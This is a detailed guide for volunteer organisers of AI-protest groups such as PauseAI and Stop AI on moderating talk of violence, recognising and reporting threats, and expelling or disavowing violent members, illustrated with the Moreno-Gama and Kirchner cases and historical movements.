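PauseAI lists seven responses to a breach: an informal conversation or reminder, a formal warning, an agreement or conditions on behaviour, removal from an event, a temporary suspension, a permanent ban, and referral to the authorities. Organisers choose according to severity and circumstances, so they can ban someone immediately for a serious threat. But the list does not match responses to particular breaches, so two moderators could treat the same post very differently. A table matching breaches to responses would make their decisions more consistent.

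| What someone does | First response | Who decides | If they do it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether violence would work | Leave the post up and answer it. | Any organiser | Offer a call, and close repeat threads. |
| Jokes about a named person getting hurt | Remove the post and warn them privately. | One moderator | Suspend for a week. |
| Praises a real attack | Remove the post, suspend for a week, and talk before they return. | Two moderators | Ban. |
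| Posts someone's home address | Remove it, and suspend them during a review. | One moderator, then two organisers | Ban. |
| Threatens someone or proposes an attack | Save a copy, remove the post, ban, and report it. | One moderator, who tells the safety contact at once | Report any new account. |

Warnings can reduce hateful language online, but only briefly. For *Short of Suspension*, Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues identified 4,327 Twitter users who regularly used hateful language and followed someone whose account Twitter had just suspended. In 2020 the researchers sent some of these users one of six warnings that they too could lose their accounts, and sent the others nothing. A warning reduced the share of hateful tweets by about 10% for a week. According to NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021), politely worded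 warnings reduced it by 15 to 20%, and the effect had faded a month later.

Those warnings came from strangers with about 100 followers, so a moderator who knows the person may do better. Still, the fading effect is a good reason to note the date of each warning and get in touch again about three weeks later. A moderator who waits for the next offence will miss people who have stopped posting but still hold the same views.

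The right length for a suspension is harder to judge. *Quantifying Feature Importance for Online Content Moderation* (2025) mentions research linking the length of a temporary suspension and the person's status to whether they offend again. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) adds that the same measure can affect people differently, and that its effects can change over time. An organiser can reasonably start with a one-week suspension, see who comes back and how they behave, and adjust.

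### Appeals and records

PauseAI's documents provide no way to appeal against a sanction. The group does promise an independent route for complaints about the safeguarding contact or senior leaders, but its documents list the external adviser who would receive them as "to be confirmed". Until the group names an adviser, volunteers have nobody independent to take such complaints to.

After established users objected to the EA Forum's ban, three moderators who had not made the original decision reviewed it. All three agreed that the forum needed a rule of this kind. Two thought the post had broken it, but they disagreed about whether it deserved a ban or only a warning. The third thought a philosophical question was acceptable because it did not call for action. The moderators replaced the ban with a warning and limited the user to one post a week and one comment every three days for the remaining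 three weeks.

The panel also apologised for a rushed notice that had left out some of the reasons for the ban. The user had posted similar material before, had tried to post more through a second account, and appeared to have lied about it. In a split vote, the panel decided not to quote the post, so readers could not fully judge the decision. It also admitted that it could not put this much effort into most cases. A small group could limit appeals to suspensions and bans, have one uninvolved organiser decide within two weeks, and publish a sentence or two about the outcome without naming the person.

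Moderators can also cause problems by not explaining their decisions. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) quotes a participant who warned that unclear decisions can lead to dissatisfaction and "fracturing in the community". Another participant complained about platforms that cite their guidelines without saying which rule someone broke.

PauseAI's most detailed instructions cover record-keeping. Whoever receives a report writes down the date, the people involved, what happened (in the person's own words where possible), what the group did and why. The report goes to a restricted inbox or folder, and local organisers then delete their own copies. They must not keep reports in shared workspaces, where other volunteers could read them.

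These instructions cover safeguarding reports, and a group needs a simpler log for ordinary removals. Someone who makes one ambiguous remark every two months may look harmless to each moderator who handles a single remark, but less so to anyone who reads six of them together. Moderators should save a copy of any worrying post before removing it, since they cannot recover it from Discord afterwards, and should not use the option to erase an account's recent messages when they ban it. PauseAI keeps records "only for as long as necessary" but does not say how long that is. Deleting minor warnings after a year would protect people from an old mistake and still let moderators see a pattern.

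### What Discord can do to a server

Discord's *Violent Extremism Policy Explainer* defines violent extremist organisations as groups with a political, ideological or religious agenda that "tolerate, advocate for, or use violence" to achieve their goals. The word "tolerate" matters to an open group because leaving praise for an attack up for weeks looks like tolerance, even if the organisers disapprove. Discord also forbids content that encourages violence, even as a joke, and may act against accounts that are merely present in a server that breaks these rules. Members who never post could therefore lose their accounts if moderation is lax.

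Discord also expects every public server to have a moderator team that deals with reports and knows when to refer something to the company's own safety staff. Those staff may join a server temporarily to investigate it. They can remove it from the listings where people find new servers, and take further action if it breaks the rules. When Discord introduced a warning system for individual users, its staff discussed whether they could adapt it for whole servers, according to Platformer's *Inside Discord’s reform movement for banned users*. Such a system would give organisers a chance to fix a problem before they lost the server.

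Discord also bans users by mistake. Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, reported that its automated system had wrongly banned more than 8,000 users for pictures of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. Staff were supposed to review each match before anyone lost an account, but a bug prevented this. Organisers can prepare for wrongful bans by giving several people administrator rights and keeping the rules, the moderation log and a mailing list outside Discord.

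Extinction Rebellion has used Mattermost, chat software that a group can run on its own server, alongside apps such as WhatsApp and Signal. Running its own server protects a group from an outside company's errors. But volunteers then have to maintain the server and handle every serious report themselves, and no outside company can remove a dangerous user from all the other servers that person belongs to. Each WhatsApp group also needs its own moderator.

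### Banning someone or keeping them talking

Moderators often have to choose between banning someone who brings up violence and continuing the conversation. The closest evidence comes from platforms shutting down whole communities, as Reddit did in 2020 when it closed about 2,000 at once. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) found that 15.6% of the affected users left the site. Those who stayed became 4.1% less toxic on average, but about 5% of all users became much more toxic. *The Great Ban* (2024), which followed 13,963 people who stayed, found that the vast majority of those who changed a lot got worse.

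People who leave may take their hostility elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (2020) followed two banned communities, r/The_Donald and r/Incels, to websites of their own. Both lost posts, active users and newcomers, but members of r/The_Donald showed more signs of toxicity and radicalisation. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) notes that the forums that replaced r/Incels grew rapidly, though they may still have been less active than the original. *Online conspiracy communities are more resilient to deplatforming* (2023) found much more toxic language in new communities on Voat, a site with looser rules, than in the Reddit communities they replaced. Users arriving from Reddit may also have affected people who had nothing to do with the ban. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that toxicity doubled in a Voat forum for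 jokes.

These studies measured hostile language, not violence, and someone banned by a protest group usually leaves alone, with no community to follow. Still, the studies suggest that a ban improves the space that imposes it but makes a small share of the people affected angrier. An ordinary forum can accept that tradeoff, but a group trying to prevent even one attack has more reason to worry about the people who become angrier.

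The main argument for banning someone who talks about violence is the effect on other members. Oswald and colleagues found that people who saw discussions as toxic or disrespectful were more likely to post nothing, so leaving violent talk up may silence the calmer members. Moderators are also volunteers without clinical training, and some people bring up violence because they enjoy the attention. But a banned person can no longer hear objections from people who share their fears, and the group won't notice if their ideas become more specific. After the man later arrested over the April attack stopped posting on Stop AI's forum, the group had little chance to learn more about him.

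A moderator can suspend someone's right to post while two organisers offer to talk to them by phone or in a small private channel. The organisers ask what has changed, who else the person talks to and whether they have thought about hurting anyone. They don't promise secrecy, and after perhaps a month they decide whether to restore access. None of the studies above tested this approach, and it takes hours that a small group may not have, so organisers should reserve it for people who seem frightened or despairing. Anyone who tries to recruit others to violence, or who returns from a suspension and praises attackers, should lose access permanently.

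### Signs that moderation is failing

Private side channels can be one of the first signs of trouble, though some are harmless, such as those local volunteers use to arrange lifts. Organisers should worry when people whose posts they have removed start inviting newcomers to a chat that no organiser belongs to, or when members arrive at public discussions with a plan already settled. If people suddenly stop discussing a subject they argued over last week, the argument may have moved to a private chat. Organisers cannot forbid private conversation, but they can apply the code to anyone who recruits from the server and ask each local group to name a moderator. They may also need to allow more angry disagreement in public, because people who can criticise the leaders openly have less need for a hidden chat.

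The strain on moderators comes from the few posts that someone has to worry about overnight and from angry replies to removals, rather than from the volume of reading. At 100 messages a day, the rate PauseAI has given, reading everything at 15 seconds a message takes 25 minutes. Signs of exhaustion include slower responses to reports, curt or missing explanations, and one or two people making nearly all the decisions. A group can reduce the strain by setting fixed shifts, having two people read anything frightening, and giving each moderator an occasional month off.

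Moderators find it harder to notice when they treat users unequally. The EA Forum's reviewers counted poor standing against the banned user, including a score of minus 38 from other users' votes. They also put substantial effort into the review because established members had appealed. Both decisions are understandable, since a record of bad posts is relevant and moderators have limited time. But an unpopular newcomer without established members to appeal for them would probably have served the whole ban.

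Organisers can check their own decisions every few months by taking ten cases from the log, hiding the names and asking a moderator who was not involved to decide them again. If the new decisions are harsher on organisers and old friends, the group has been excusing people it likes. Organisers can also use the log to check whether most reports come from one side of an internal argument. During a dispute over tactics, members may report one another's posts to win it, and a moderator who knows people on only one side can easily help that side without meaning to.

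## Recognising a threat and reporting it

Removing a post does not change what its author intends. Organisers occasionally have to judge whether someone on their server might really hurt people, and whether to tell the police. Many attackers tell others what they intend, or hint at it, before they act. Researchers call this leakage, and it may help organisers judge a threat.

### What attackers reveal

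*Bombing Alone* (2014), by Paul Gill, John Horgan and Paige Deckert, used news reports and other public records to study 119 people in the United States and Europe who had planned or carried out terrorist attacks, mostly alone. In 82% of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plot, and in 79% they knew about the person's extremist beliefs. In 64%, the person had told relatives or friends about their intention to take part in terrorism.

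Later studies had similar results. In 2018, Bart Schuurman and colleagues examined 55 lone attackers and concluded that they were generally bad at keeping secrets and often gave away their motives and abilities months or years before attacking. In an FBI study published that year of 63 "active shooters", people who set out to kill in a public or crowded place, 56% had leaked an intention to commit violence.

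Figures like these depend on what people remember. After an attack, neighbours recall remarks they hardly noticed at the time, which pushes the numbers up. Including failed plots also raises them, since some plots failed because the plotter talked. But journalists never find everyone who heard something, so some leakage goes uncounted.

Attackers seldom warn their targets. In a 1999 study, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil looked at 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police. A group that watches only for open threats will therefore miss most warning signs, which are more likely to reach a friend, a fellow volunteer or a stranger in a private message.

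### Why friends hesitate

People who notice worrying behaviour usually try to deal with it themselves. In the FBI study, at least one person spoke directly to the future shooter about it in 83% of cases, at least one did nothing in 54%, and at least one told the police in 41%. The figures overlap because several people had often noticed the same shooter's behaviour.

American research on school attacks helps explain the silence. The Secret Service and the Department of Education found that in 81% of 37 attacks, at least one other person had known about the plan. Researchers later interviewed some of these people and found that many had thought an attack unlikely or had expected to have more time. Some had also expected the school to respond badly if they spoke up.

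Close friends can find it hardest to report a threat. In 2016 Michael Williams, Horgan and William Evans reported that friends may be best placed to notice someone turning to violent extremism, but fear of damaging the friendship makes them reluctant to act. Paul Thomas, Michele Grossman and colleagues interviewed people in British communities in 2017 about reporting someone close to them. Most saw reporting as a last step, after trying to change the person's mind. They also preferred talking face to face with local police to ringing a counter-terrorism hotline.

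Activists have their own reasons to hesitate before reporting a threat to the police. The FBI spied on Martin Luther King Jr., and British undercover officers spent years inside animal rights groups, so reporting a fellow activist can feel like joining the other side. Members may also fear bad publicity. A named safety contact helps with both problems, because a worried member can tell someone they trust without having to decide alone whether to involve the police.

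### Why words alone predict badly

The leakage studies start with attackers and work backwards, so they cannot show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone. On a large server, whether a warning sign is useful depends on that number.

A rule for spotting worrying posts can seem accurate and still flag mostly harmless people when very few people intend violence. In a hypothetical server of 10,000 people, one person intends violence, and moderators use a rule that flags 90% of people who intend violence and 1% of everyone else. The rule has a 90% chance of flagging the dangerous person, but it also flags about 100 of the other 9,999. The chance that any particular flagged person is dangerous is therefore 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 100), or less than 1%.

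A second sign might appear in half of real attackers and only one in 1,000 other people. If the two signs are independent, the chance that the dangerous person shows both is 45%, and the expected number of harmless people who show both is 100 ÷ 1,000, or 0.1. The probability that someone who shows both signs is dangerous is therefore 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.1), or about 82%.

The drawback of this improvement is that, across 20 servers like this one, the two signs together would on average miss 11 attackers. They would pick out the other nine, along with two harmless people.

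It also depends on the signs being independent, which they often aren't. Suppose the second sign is searching for where a chief executive works. People who post furiously about that executive are more likely than others to make that search, perhaps because they are planning a lawful protest. If 2% of the harmless people already flagged have made it, the probability falls from 82% to about 18%. Even with independent signs, the probability falls from 82% to about 31% if only one person in 100,000 intends violence.

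The most useful second sign is usually something the person has done. Fein and Vossekuil distinguished between making a threat and posing one. A person poses a threat by moving towards an attack, for instance by getting a weapon, visiting a building to study its entrances or collecting home addresses. A man who writes that executives deserve to suffer and has just asked a friend to store a gun for him is in a different category from someone who has only written something similar.

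Words alone still justify a friendly conversation, which does little harm if the person turns out not to be a threat. Reporting everyone the first rule flags would expose about 100 harmless people to a police investigation, and the police would probably stop taking the group's calls seriously.

### Daniel Moreno-Gama

Daniel Moreno-Gama, from Texas, was about 18 when he joined PauseAI's public server in 2024. Prosecutors accuse him of the attack on Sam Altman's home on 10 April 2026, and he has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. Several people came across him before the attack, but each saw only part of what later became public.

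PauseAI's moderators saw the most of his writing but had the least evidence of his intentions. Goldman quoted one of his 34 messages, from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners write similar things before a march. PauseAI says none of his messages openly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him "out of caution". PauseAI did not say which one.

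A warning was a reasonable response to one unclear message. It made the limit clear to him but didn't help the moderator find out whether anything was wrong. The moderator could also have asked what he wanted people to do and offered him a call or a job with a local group. He might have ignored the offer or given a harmless answer that was true at the time.

By January 2026 he had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The organisers had only his introduction and this question, which a cautious newcomer might ask about any group's rules. They answered with a flat yes. They could have written, "Yes, if you promote it. Why do you ask?" That would have enforced the same rule and given him a reason to reply.

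According to Longview Investigations, his username there was "Butlerian Jihad", almost the same as the one he used on PauseAI's server. The name refers to a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, so someone could easily choose it as a joke. But anyone who had seen both accounts could have connected an ambiguous post with a question about violence. The two groups do not work together, and apparently nobody made the connection.

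He made his most serious remark to journalists. Longview's reporters, who were making a podcast series about AI, noticed the question on Stop AI's forum, and one of them messaged him privately to ask what he meant. He replied that he was interested in attacking technology executives, using Luigi Mangione's name as a verb. He then agreed to an interview, which took place remotely in late January.

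He was more guarded on the record. When the interviewer asked whether people should stop human extinction by any means necessary, he paused for a long time and declined to comment. Asked whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person would not make much difference. He said he did not agree with what Mangione did, but found it interesting that many people could excuse it.

In his answer about Altman, he objected that killing wouldn't be useful, not that it was wrong. A person who rejects violence only because one attacker achieves little may change their mind if they come to believe others would follow. According to Longview, law enforcement officials say a document Moreno-Gama was carrying when police arrested him expressed the hope of inspiring others. If someone's only objection to violence is that it wouldn't work, an organiser should ask what they would think if it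 did.

Longview's article about the interview does not mention whether anyone there alerted the police or either group. Journalists have good reason not to pass on what sources tell them, because people with extreme views would otherwise stop talking to reporters. Volunteers in a protest group have not promised confidentiality, so if one of them had received that private message, they should have told the safety contact and the police the same day.

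The police might not have been able to do much. As Longview describes it, the message named no particular victim, date or weapon, and he later told the interviewer that nobody should kill Altman. But officers could have visited him or spoken to his family, and they would have had his name on file. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that prosecutors say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses. Compiling such a list turns worrying talk into a serious warning, but nobody on a chat server was likely to see it.

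Even a long conversation might not have revealed the danger. Moreno-Gama's lawyer says that he had acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and is now receiving treatment. The interviewer, who had questioned him in January, remembered an "earnest, cogent 19-year-old". Both may be right, since a person's state of mind can change greatly in ten weeks. An organiser can therefore learn little from one reassuring call about the person's condition months later.

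Moreno-Gama faces both state and federal charges. In July a San Francisco judge scheduled a preliminary hearing in the state case for 19 August. The court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment instead of ordinary prosecution), but his lawyer said the defence was not pursuing it at that stage.

### Sam Kirchner

Stop AI's organisers knew Sam Kirchner far better than anyone knew Moreno-Gama online. He had co-founded the group, and its core members had once lived together in a house in West Oakland. In November 2025 he was awaiting trial with Guido Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn for blocking OpenAI's doors. The group had just elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, who wanted a more hopeful message than Kirchner did.

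His friends had already noticed that he was struggling. Kaufmyn told UnHerd that he seemed "really depressed" and that she had wanted to help, but he was always guarded. He had become frantic that AI might kill his sister. Another ally had sometimes urged him to tone things down and take a breath. But he had publicly committed to nonviolence many times, and his friends believed him.

At that stage they saw a man in distress, and most distressed people never attack anyone. But he needed help whether or not he was dangerous. The others could have asked him to rest from organising, found a friend outside the movement to stay close to him, or gone with him to see a doctor. Remmelt Ellen, an adviser to Stop AI, later wrote that he felt responsible for not realising that Kirchner might act out to this extent.

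The crisis began on Sunday 16 November. This account comes from Kirchner's colleagues; a reporter tried to reach him but could not. He stormed out of a planning meeting after an argument about the wording for a demonstration. That evening he demanded access to the group's money. Hall refused because he worried about how Kirchner might spend it, and Kirchner allegedly punched him several times in the head. Kaufmyn went with Hall to hospital, where staff examined Hall for concussion.

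Kirchner apologised afterwards, but he also told Hall that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". By Monday, the organisers knew that he had tried to get money for an unexplained purpose, had given up the group's central rule of nonviolence and had allegedly hurt someone. Hall feared that he might get a weapon and use it against people at AI companies.

Members called the San Francisco police that day, but Hall and Kaufmyn say that nothing came of the call. The organisers could have followed up with a written summary, asked for a reference number and an officer's name, and rung again when they heard nothing. They could also have asked whether the city had a mental health crisis team that would visit him.

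The group expelled Kirchner after the assault, so he lost his role and much of his social contact in the same week as a court date. The organisers kept talking to him until Thursday evening. According to their statement, which Techdirt reproduced, they did not think he was an immediate threat or had a weapon, and he had agreed to publicly acknowledge what he had done.

They apparently did not warn the companies during those four days, a defensible judgement because a security alert might have cut him off from the only people he was still speaking to. But the hearing on Friday 21 November was predictably stressful, and somebody could have arranged to collect him from home and go with him.

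Kirchner posted online shortly before four on Friday morning that he was no longer part of Stop AI. KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial* reported that he then missed the hearing and the judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Members who went to his home found it unlocked. His laptop and phone were still there, but his bicycle and camping gear were gone.

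The new information made what the organisers already knew look much worse, so they called the police again and notified security staff at the major AI companies. OpenAI told employees in San Francisco to stay inside, and to remove their badges and avoid clothing with the company's logo when they left. The next day Stop AI published its account and named him, so that people it had not reached would know.

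Accounts differ on whether he made a specific threat. Stop AI said it knew of none. But callers told the police he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and kill people, according to the San Francisco Standard's reporting, which Techdirt relayed. Perhaps different people had heard different things, or perhaps a fear about what he might do turned into a claim about what he had said as it passed from person to person.

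The difference matters because police later warned that Kirchner could be armed and dangerous. Officers who expect a gun may react very differently to a frightened man on a bicycle. Anyone reporting a threat should say which words they heard themselves, what someone else told them and what they only fear.

Stop AI's public statement ended with a message telling Kirchner that the group cared about him and that, as far as it knew, he had not yet done anything he could not come back from. One critic objected that the statement also closed with campaign slogans on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. The criticism is fair, but the personal message had a purpose, because someone who believes their life is already ruined has less reason to stop.

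No attack followed, but nobody can say whether the warnings prevented one or Kirchner never intended one. He was still missing in April 2026. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that no one in Stop AI had seen him when Kaufmyn went on trial later that spring, and that she turned to the livestream camera to ask him to get in touch.

City Journal blames the group's ideas for giving his fixation a moral justification, but credits the group with alerting the police and publicising his disappearance. That credit is deserved, because friends often keep quiet. The organisers reported a founder of their own group to the police within about a day of the alleged assault, and again when the facts changed. Since then, members of Extinction Rebellion have been mentoring Stop AI in "regenerative culture", which aims at healthy relationships through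 mutual care. The mentoring addresses a problem from the months before the assault, when his friends could see that he was unwell but did not know how to reach him.

### A procedure

An organiser who is worried about someone should talk to them, record what happened, consult a second person and then decide whether to report. If someone may be about to hurt themselves or others, the organiser should call the emergency services before taking these steps.

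**Talk.** The best person to start the conversation is someone the member already likes. They should ask plainly, because a vague question gets a vague answer:

"I read what you wrote last night and I'm worried about you. Are you thinking about hurting anyone, or yourself? Has something happened this week?"

A 2014 review by Tommy Dazzi and colleagues found no sign that asking people about suicide makes them suicidal. There is less research on asking about violence, but organisers have little reason to think that a calm question would give someone the idea. If the person says they are considering violence, the organiser needs to know whether they have a target, a date or a weapon. The organiser should not promise secrecy, pretend to agree in order to learn more, or meet the person alone if there has already been violence. They also should not search the person's home or follow them, because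 this is dangerous and could spoil evidence.

The organiser should write down the exact words, the date and time with the time zone, and who else was present. On Discord they should save the account's ID number as well as its username, because people can change their usernames. A screenshot should include the messages before and after the worrying one.

After the April attack, a PauseAI moderator began removing Moreno-Gama's messages, as the group usually did when it banned someone. Others stopped the moderator once they realised that investigators might need the messages.

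The organiser should consult the safety contact and one other person the same day. They should look for anything the organiser missed and check the log for earlier incidents. They should not be able to veto a report, because a group that needs unanimous agreement will wait too long. If either of them thinks the police should know, one of them should call.

If someone is angry or despairing but has mentioned no plan, the group can usually handle the matter itself and stay in touch with them. It should report the person if they say they want to attack someone, even without giving details, or if they make worrying statements and also do something such as seek a weapon, collect addresses or assault a colleague. If the person suddenly disappears, the group should reopen the case even if it looked settled.

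**Report.** Different people need different information.

| Whom to tell | When | What to send |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency services | Someone may be hurt soon. | Name, photograph, likely location, any weapon, and the exact words. |
| Local police or the national terrorism tip line | The person has expressed a wish to attack, or worrying acts have accumulated, but nothing looks immediate. | A one-page account with dates, copies of messages and account IDs. Ask for a reference number. |
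| The possible victim, or their company's security staff | The target is identifiable. | Who made the threat, what they said, and the police reference. Leave out guesses and medical details. |
| The chat platform | The person used an account there. | Links to the messages and the account ID, before deleting anything. |
| Another group's safety contact | The person is active there too. | The username and a short factual reason to be alert. |
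| A relative or close friend | The person seems ill or suicidal, and contact would not put anyone at risk. | What the organiser has noticed, and how to reach a crisis line. |

A first report can be very short:

"On 3 March at 21:40 London time, a member of our server sent me the attached private message, saying he wanted to attack staff at a named company. I have met him twice. I don't know whether he has a weapon. Another member told me he has been asking about the building's entrances, but I haven't seen those messages. I have also attached his account ID and the surrounding conversation. Please give me a reference number and someone to contact if I learn more."

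Organisers should also know the law where they live. In Britain, anyone who withholds information they know or believe might help prevent an act of terrorism commits a crime, unless they have a reasonable excuse. American law generally does not require ordinary people to report such information. European data protection rules restrict what groups may share about their members, but allow sharing that is necessary to protect someone's life.

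After the report, one person should remain responsible for passing new facts to the police, asking them whether the group should stay in contact with the member, and telling whoever first raised the alarm that someone acted on it. The group should name the member publicly only if people it cannot reach directly may be in danger, as Stop AI did after Kirchner vanished. If the worry proves unfounded, an organiser should tell the member what the group reported and why, and restore their access. The log should also record that the group cleared them, so that moderators who search it later don't find only the suspicion.

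## Expelling members and disavowing violence

Organisers who report someone to the police must still decide whether that person can remain in the group and what to tell everyone else. They may have to expel a member, distance the group from an ally, or condemn an attack by someone who never belonged. People call all of these "disavowal", but they need different evidence and timing.

| | Expelling a member | Distancing from an allied group | Condemning an outsider's attack |
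|---|---|---|---|
| **Who speaks** | The organisers whom the rules authorise to decide, to the member first | The leadership, after asking members | One spokesperson, with a deputy |
| **How soon** | Suspend the same day and decide within weeks | Before the ally acts, if its plans are known | Condemn the attack within hours, and add facts as the group checks them |
| **How specific** | Name the rule and the conduct | Name the tactic, not the ally's character | Name the act and any link to the group |
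| **What evidence** | Witnesses, messages and the member's reply | The ally's own words and actions | The group's own records |

When a group announces that it has "expelled" a stranger, it implies that he was a member. If it condemns a peaceful blockade as harshly as a firebombing, it has no stronger language left for an actual firebombing.

### Expelling a member

In May 1959 an all-white jury in Monroe, North Carolina, acquitted a white man accused of trying to rape a pregnant Black woman. Robert F. Williams, who led the local branch of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the largest US civil rights organisation, told reporters at the courthouse that Black people would have to meet violence with violence, and lynching with lynching. Roy Wilkins, the NAACP's national head, telephoned him the next day. Williams confirmed the remark but said he spoke only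 for himself, and Wilkins suspended him at once. A committee heard his side in June and set the suspension at six months. In July delegates to the national convention upheld it by 764 votes to 14.

The NAACP's procedure was good. Wilkins checked the quotation with Williams before acting, the suspension took effect immediately, and people other than Wilkins reviewed it. The NAACP was less clear about what Williams had done wrong. Williams explained that he meant self-defence on the spot, not revenge, and the convention that upheld his suspension also reaffirmed the right to self-defence. King drew the line more precisely in a reply to Williams that autumn. He accepted that even Gandhi had not condemned self-defence, but objected to organised violence as a way of winning rights.

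Wilkins had reason to hurry, because southern officials were trying to shut the NAACP down and Alabama had barred it since 1956. The suspension stopped Williams from speaking for the NAACP, but he kept his audience. He started his own newsletter that summer and later wrote *Negroes with Guns*, which influenced the founders of the Black Panther Party. An organiser who expels a popular member should expect them to keep their audience, and should explain the decision well enough for that audience to understand it.

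Expulsion also ends contact with someone who may be dangerous. Paul Hill's church excommunicated him in 1993 after he defended the murder of David Gunn, a year before he killed two people. The church could hardly have kept him in good standing, and nothing suggests that a milder response would have stopped him. But his views were public and he often protested outside a clinic in the same city, so people had reason to watch him after his expulsion. A group that expels someone for defending murder should also report any worrying acts to the police and warn possible targets.

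In November 2019, Extinction Rebellion's co-founder Roger Hallam belittled the Holocaust in an interview with the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, treating it as one more episode in a long history of genocides. The group's German branch quickly announced that he was no longer welcome there. In Britain, the group denounced his words, said he had spoken in a personal capacity while promoting a book, and referred the matter to its internal conflict team. It preferred a restorative outcome, one that repairs the harm, but did not rule out excluding him. Hallam apologised.

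The German branch responded more clearly. It controlled its own membership, so it could exclude Hallam without first settling his place in the whole movement. The British process might have persuaded him to make amends, but outsiders saw a co-founder insult Holocaust victims and stay. His remarks had not called for violence, so a group would need a separate rule against demeaning people to sanction such remarks fairly. Hallam later helped found Just Stop Oil, so he too found another platform.

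A small group can copy the NAACP's order of events without holding a convention. Two organisers suspend the person and tell them which rule they appear to have broken. The person replies in writing or on a call, and someone who is neither their friend nor their rival decides within two weeks. The group then takes back passwords, keys and any right to speak for it. Volunteers need only a brief message:

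"Sam has left the group after breaking our rule against threats. Sam can't speak for us or use our accounts. Please don't contact Sam on our behalf or discuss the details in public channels. If you're worried about your safety or about Sam, talk to the safety contact."

### Distancing from allied groups

Organisers can't expel an allied group that has its own leaders; they can only stop cooperating with it. After Gunn's murder, anti-abortion activists disagreed over whether they could work with people who defended it. At a meeting in Chicago in 1994, some refused to denounce Hill's position. Flip Benham, the new head of Operation Rescue's national organisation, insisted on nonviolence, and several of those who disagreed founded the American Coalition of Life Activists, which circulated "wanted"-style posters of doctors who performed abortions. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled that the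 posters were threats and that the constitutional right to free speech did not protect them.

The split left the most extreme activists in a group with few moderates to restrain them. But Benham could now say truthfully that people who justified murder did not belong in Operation Rescue, and police and clinics could see more easily which activists to worry about.

A public break with someone is less convincing when the two sides are also fighting about something else. In 2010 the board of Operation Rescue, which Troy Newman then led from Kansas, publicly broke with Randall Terry, the founder of the original organisation. Terry had responded to George Tiller's murder the year before by calling Tiller a mass murderer who had reaped what he sowed. His response was a good reason to break with him, but he and Newman were also fighting over who owned the name "Operation Rescue", so an outsider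 could not tell how much of the break was about violence.

Animal rights groups have had to decide how to treat the Animal Liberation Front, which has no leaders to negotiate with or members to expel. The Humane Society of the United States, a large charity that lobbies and campaigns, rejects the Front's methods. After firebombs hit one animal researcher's home and another's car in Santa Cruz, California, in 2008, the Humane Society added $2,500 to the reward for information about the attackers. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals has declined to condemn the Front, and in the 1990s it gave about $45,000 towards the legal defence of Rodney Coronado, who went to prison for an arson attack on a university laboratory.

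Paying for someone's lawyer does not mean supporting arson, since everyone deserves a defence. Opponents nonetheless cited the grant for years as proof that the group backed terrorists. They also attacked the Humane Society for employing a man who had supported the Front when he was younger but had since changed his mind. A group could satisfy such critics only by rejecting people who have changed, but a movement that wants people to give up violence needs groups that will accept them.

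Extinction Rebellion had to distance itself from some of its own members over a plan to close Heathrow Airport in the summer of 2019. The planners wanted to fly small drones at about head height inside the airport's exclusion zone, well away from aircraft, so that safety rules would force managers to ground flights. The proposal reached the press while members were still debating it, and the group spent weeks defending a plan it had not approved. It dropped the idea in June, and when Hallam and others revived it under another name, Extinction Rebellion publicly said the action was not its own. Police arrested several of the planners before the action, and flights continued.

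Changing the name only partly protected Extinction Rebellion, because reporters still described the drone group as an offshoot. An organiser can help reporters by stating the decision and its date: "We voted against this on 16 June. The people doing it are acting for themselves." An organisation that has been silent for months will find this harder to say.

Groups in some coalitions agree in advance not to criticise one another in public. The best-known example is the St Paul Principles, adopted for protests at the 2008 Republican convention in St Paul, Minnesota. The groups promised to respect a diversity of tactics, to separate different kinds of action by time or place, to keep criticism inside the movement, and not to help the police act against activists.

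The separation rule is useful even for groups that dislike one another. A family at a lawful march should not discover that a blockade has begun around them. The promise of silence also has some point, because allies who argue through reporters find it harder to talk privately, and officials can exploit the quarrel. But a group that kept the last two promises literally could not have warned the public about Sam Kirchner or telephoned the police. Coalition partners can limit the agreement:

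"We will raise complaints about each other's peaceful tactics in private first. We may still tell the public that an action isn't ours. Nothing here stops anyone from condemning violence, warning a possible victim or calling the police."

A lawful group might refuse even this version, since it may need to explain publicly why it opposes blockades. PauseAI and Stop AI do not cooperate, but both condemned violence when a threat led OpenAI to lock down its offices in November 2025, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported. They did not need a joint statement, and neither had to defend the other's methods.

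### Operation Rescue and the murder of George Tiller

Scott Roeder shot George Tiller on Sunday 31 May 2009 in the church where Tiller was serving as an usher. Operation Rescue, which had campaigned against Tiller for years, condemned the killing as "a cowardly act", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Operation Rescue claims Tiller murder suspect was never a member*. By Monday reporters had found comments under Roeder's name on the group's website. Catholic News Agency (2009) reported that one compared Tiller to the Nazi doctor Josef Mengele and called for someone to stop him.

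Newman responded that Roeder "has never been a member, contributor, or volunteer with Operation Rescue". He said Roeder "may have posted" on the open blog, as thousands of people had, including supporters of abortion rights.

Roeder disputed this from jail. He said he had given the group at least $1,000 and still had receipts. In his car, police had found the phone number of Cheryl Sullenger, one of the group's senior staff. Sullenger at first denied any contact with him, then said he used to call to ask when Tiller's court hearings were and that she had told him. She had gone to prison in the late 1980s for conspiring to bomb a California clinic, and said she had since rejected violence.

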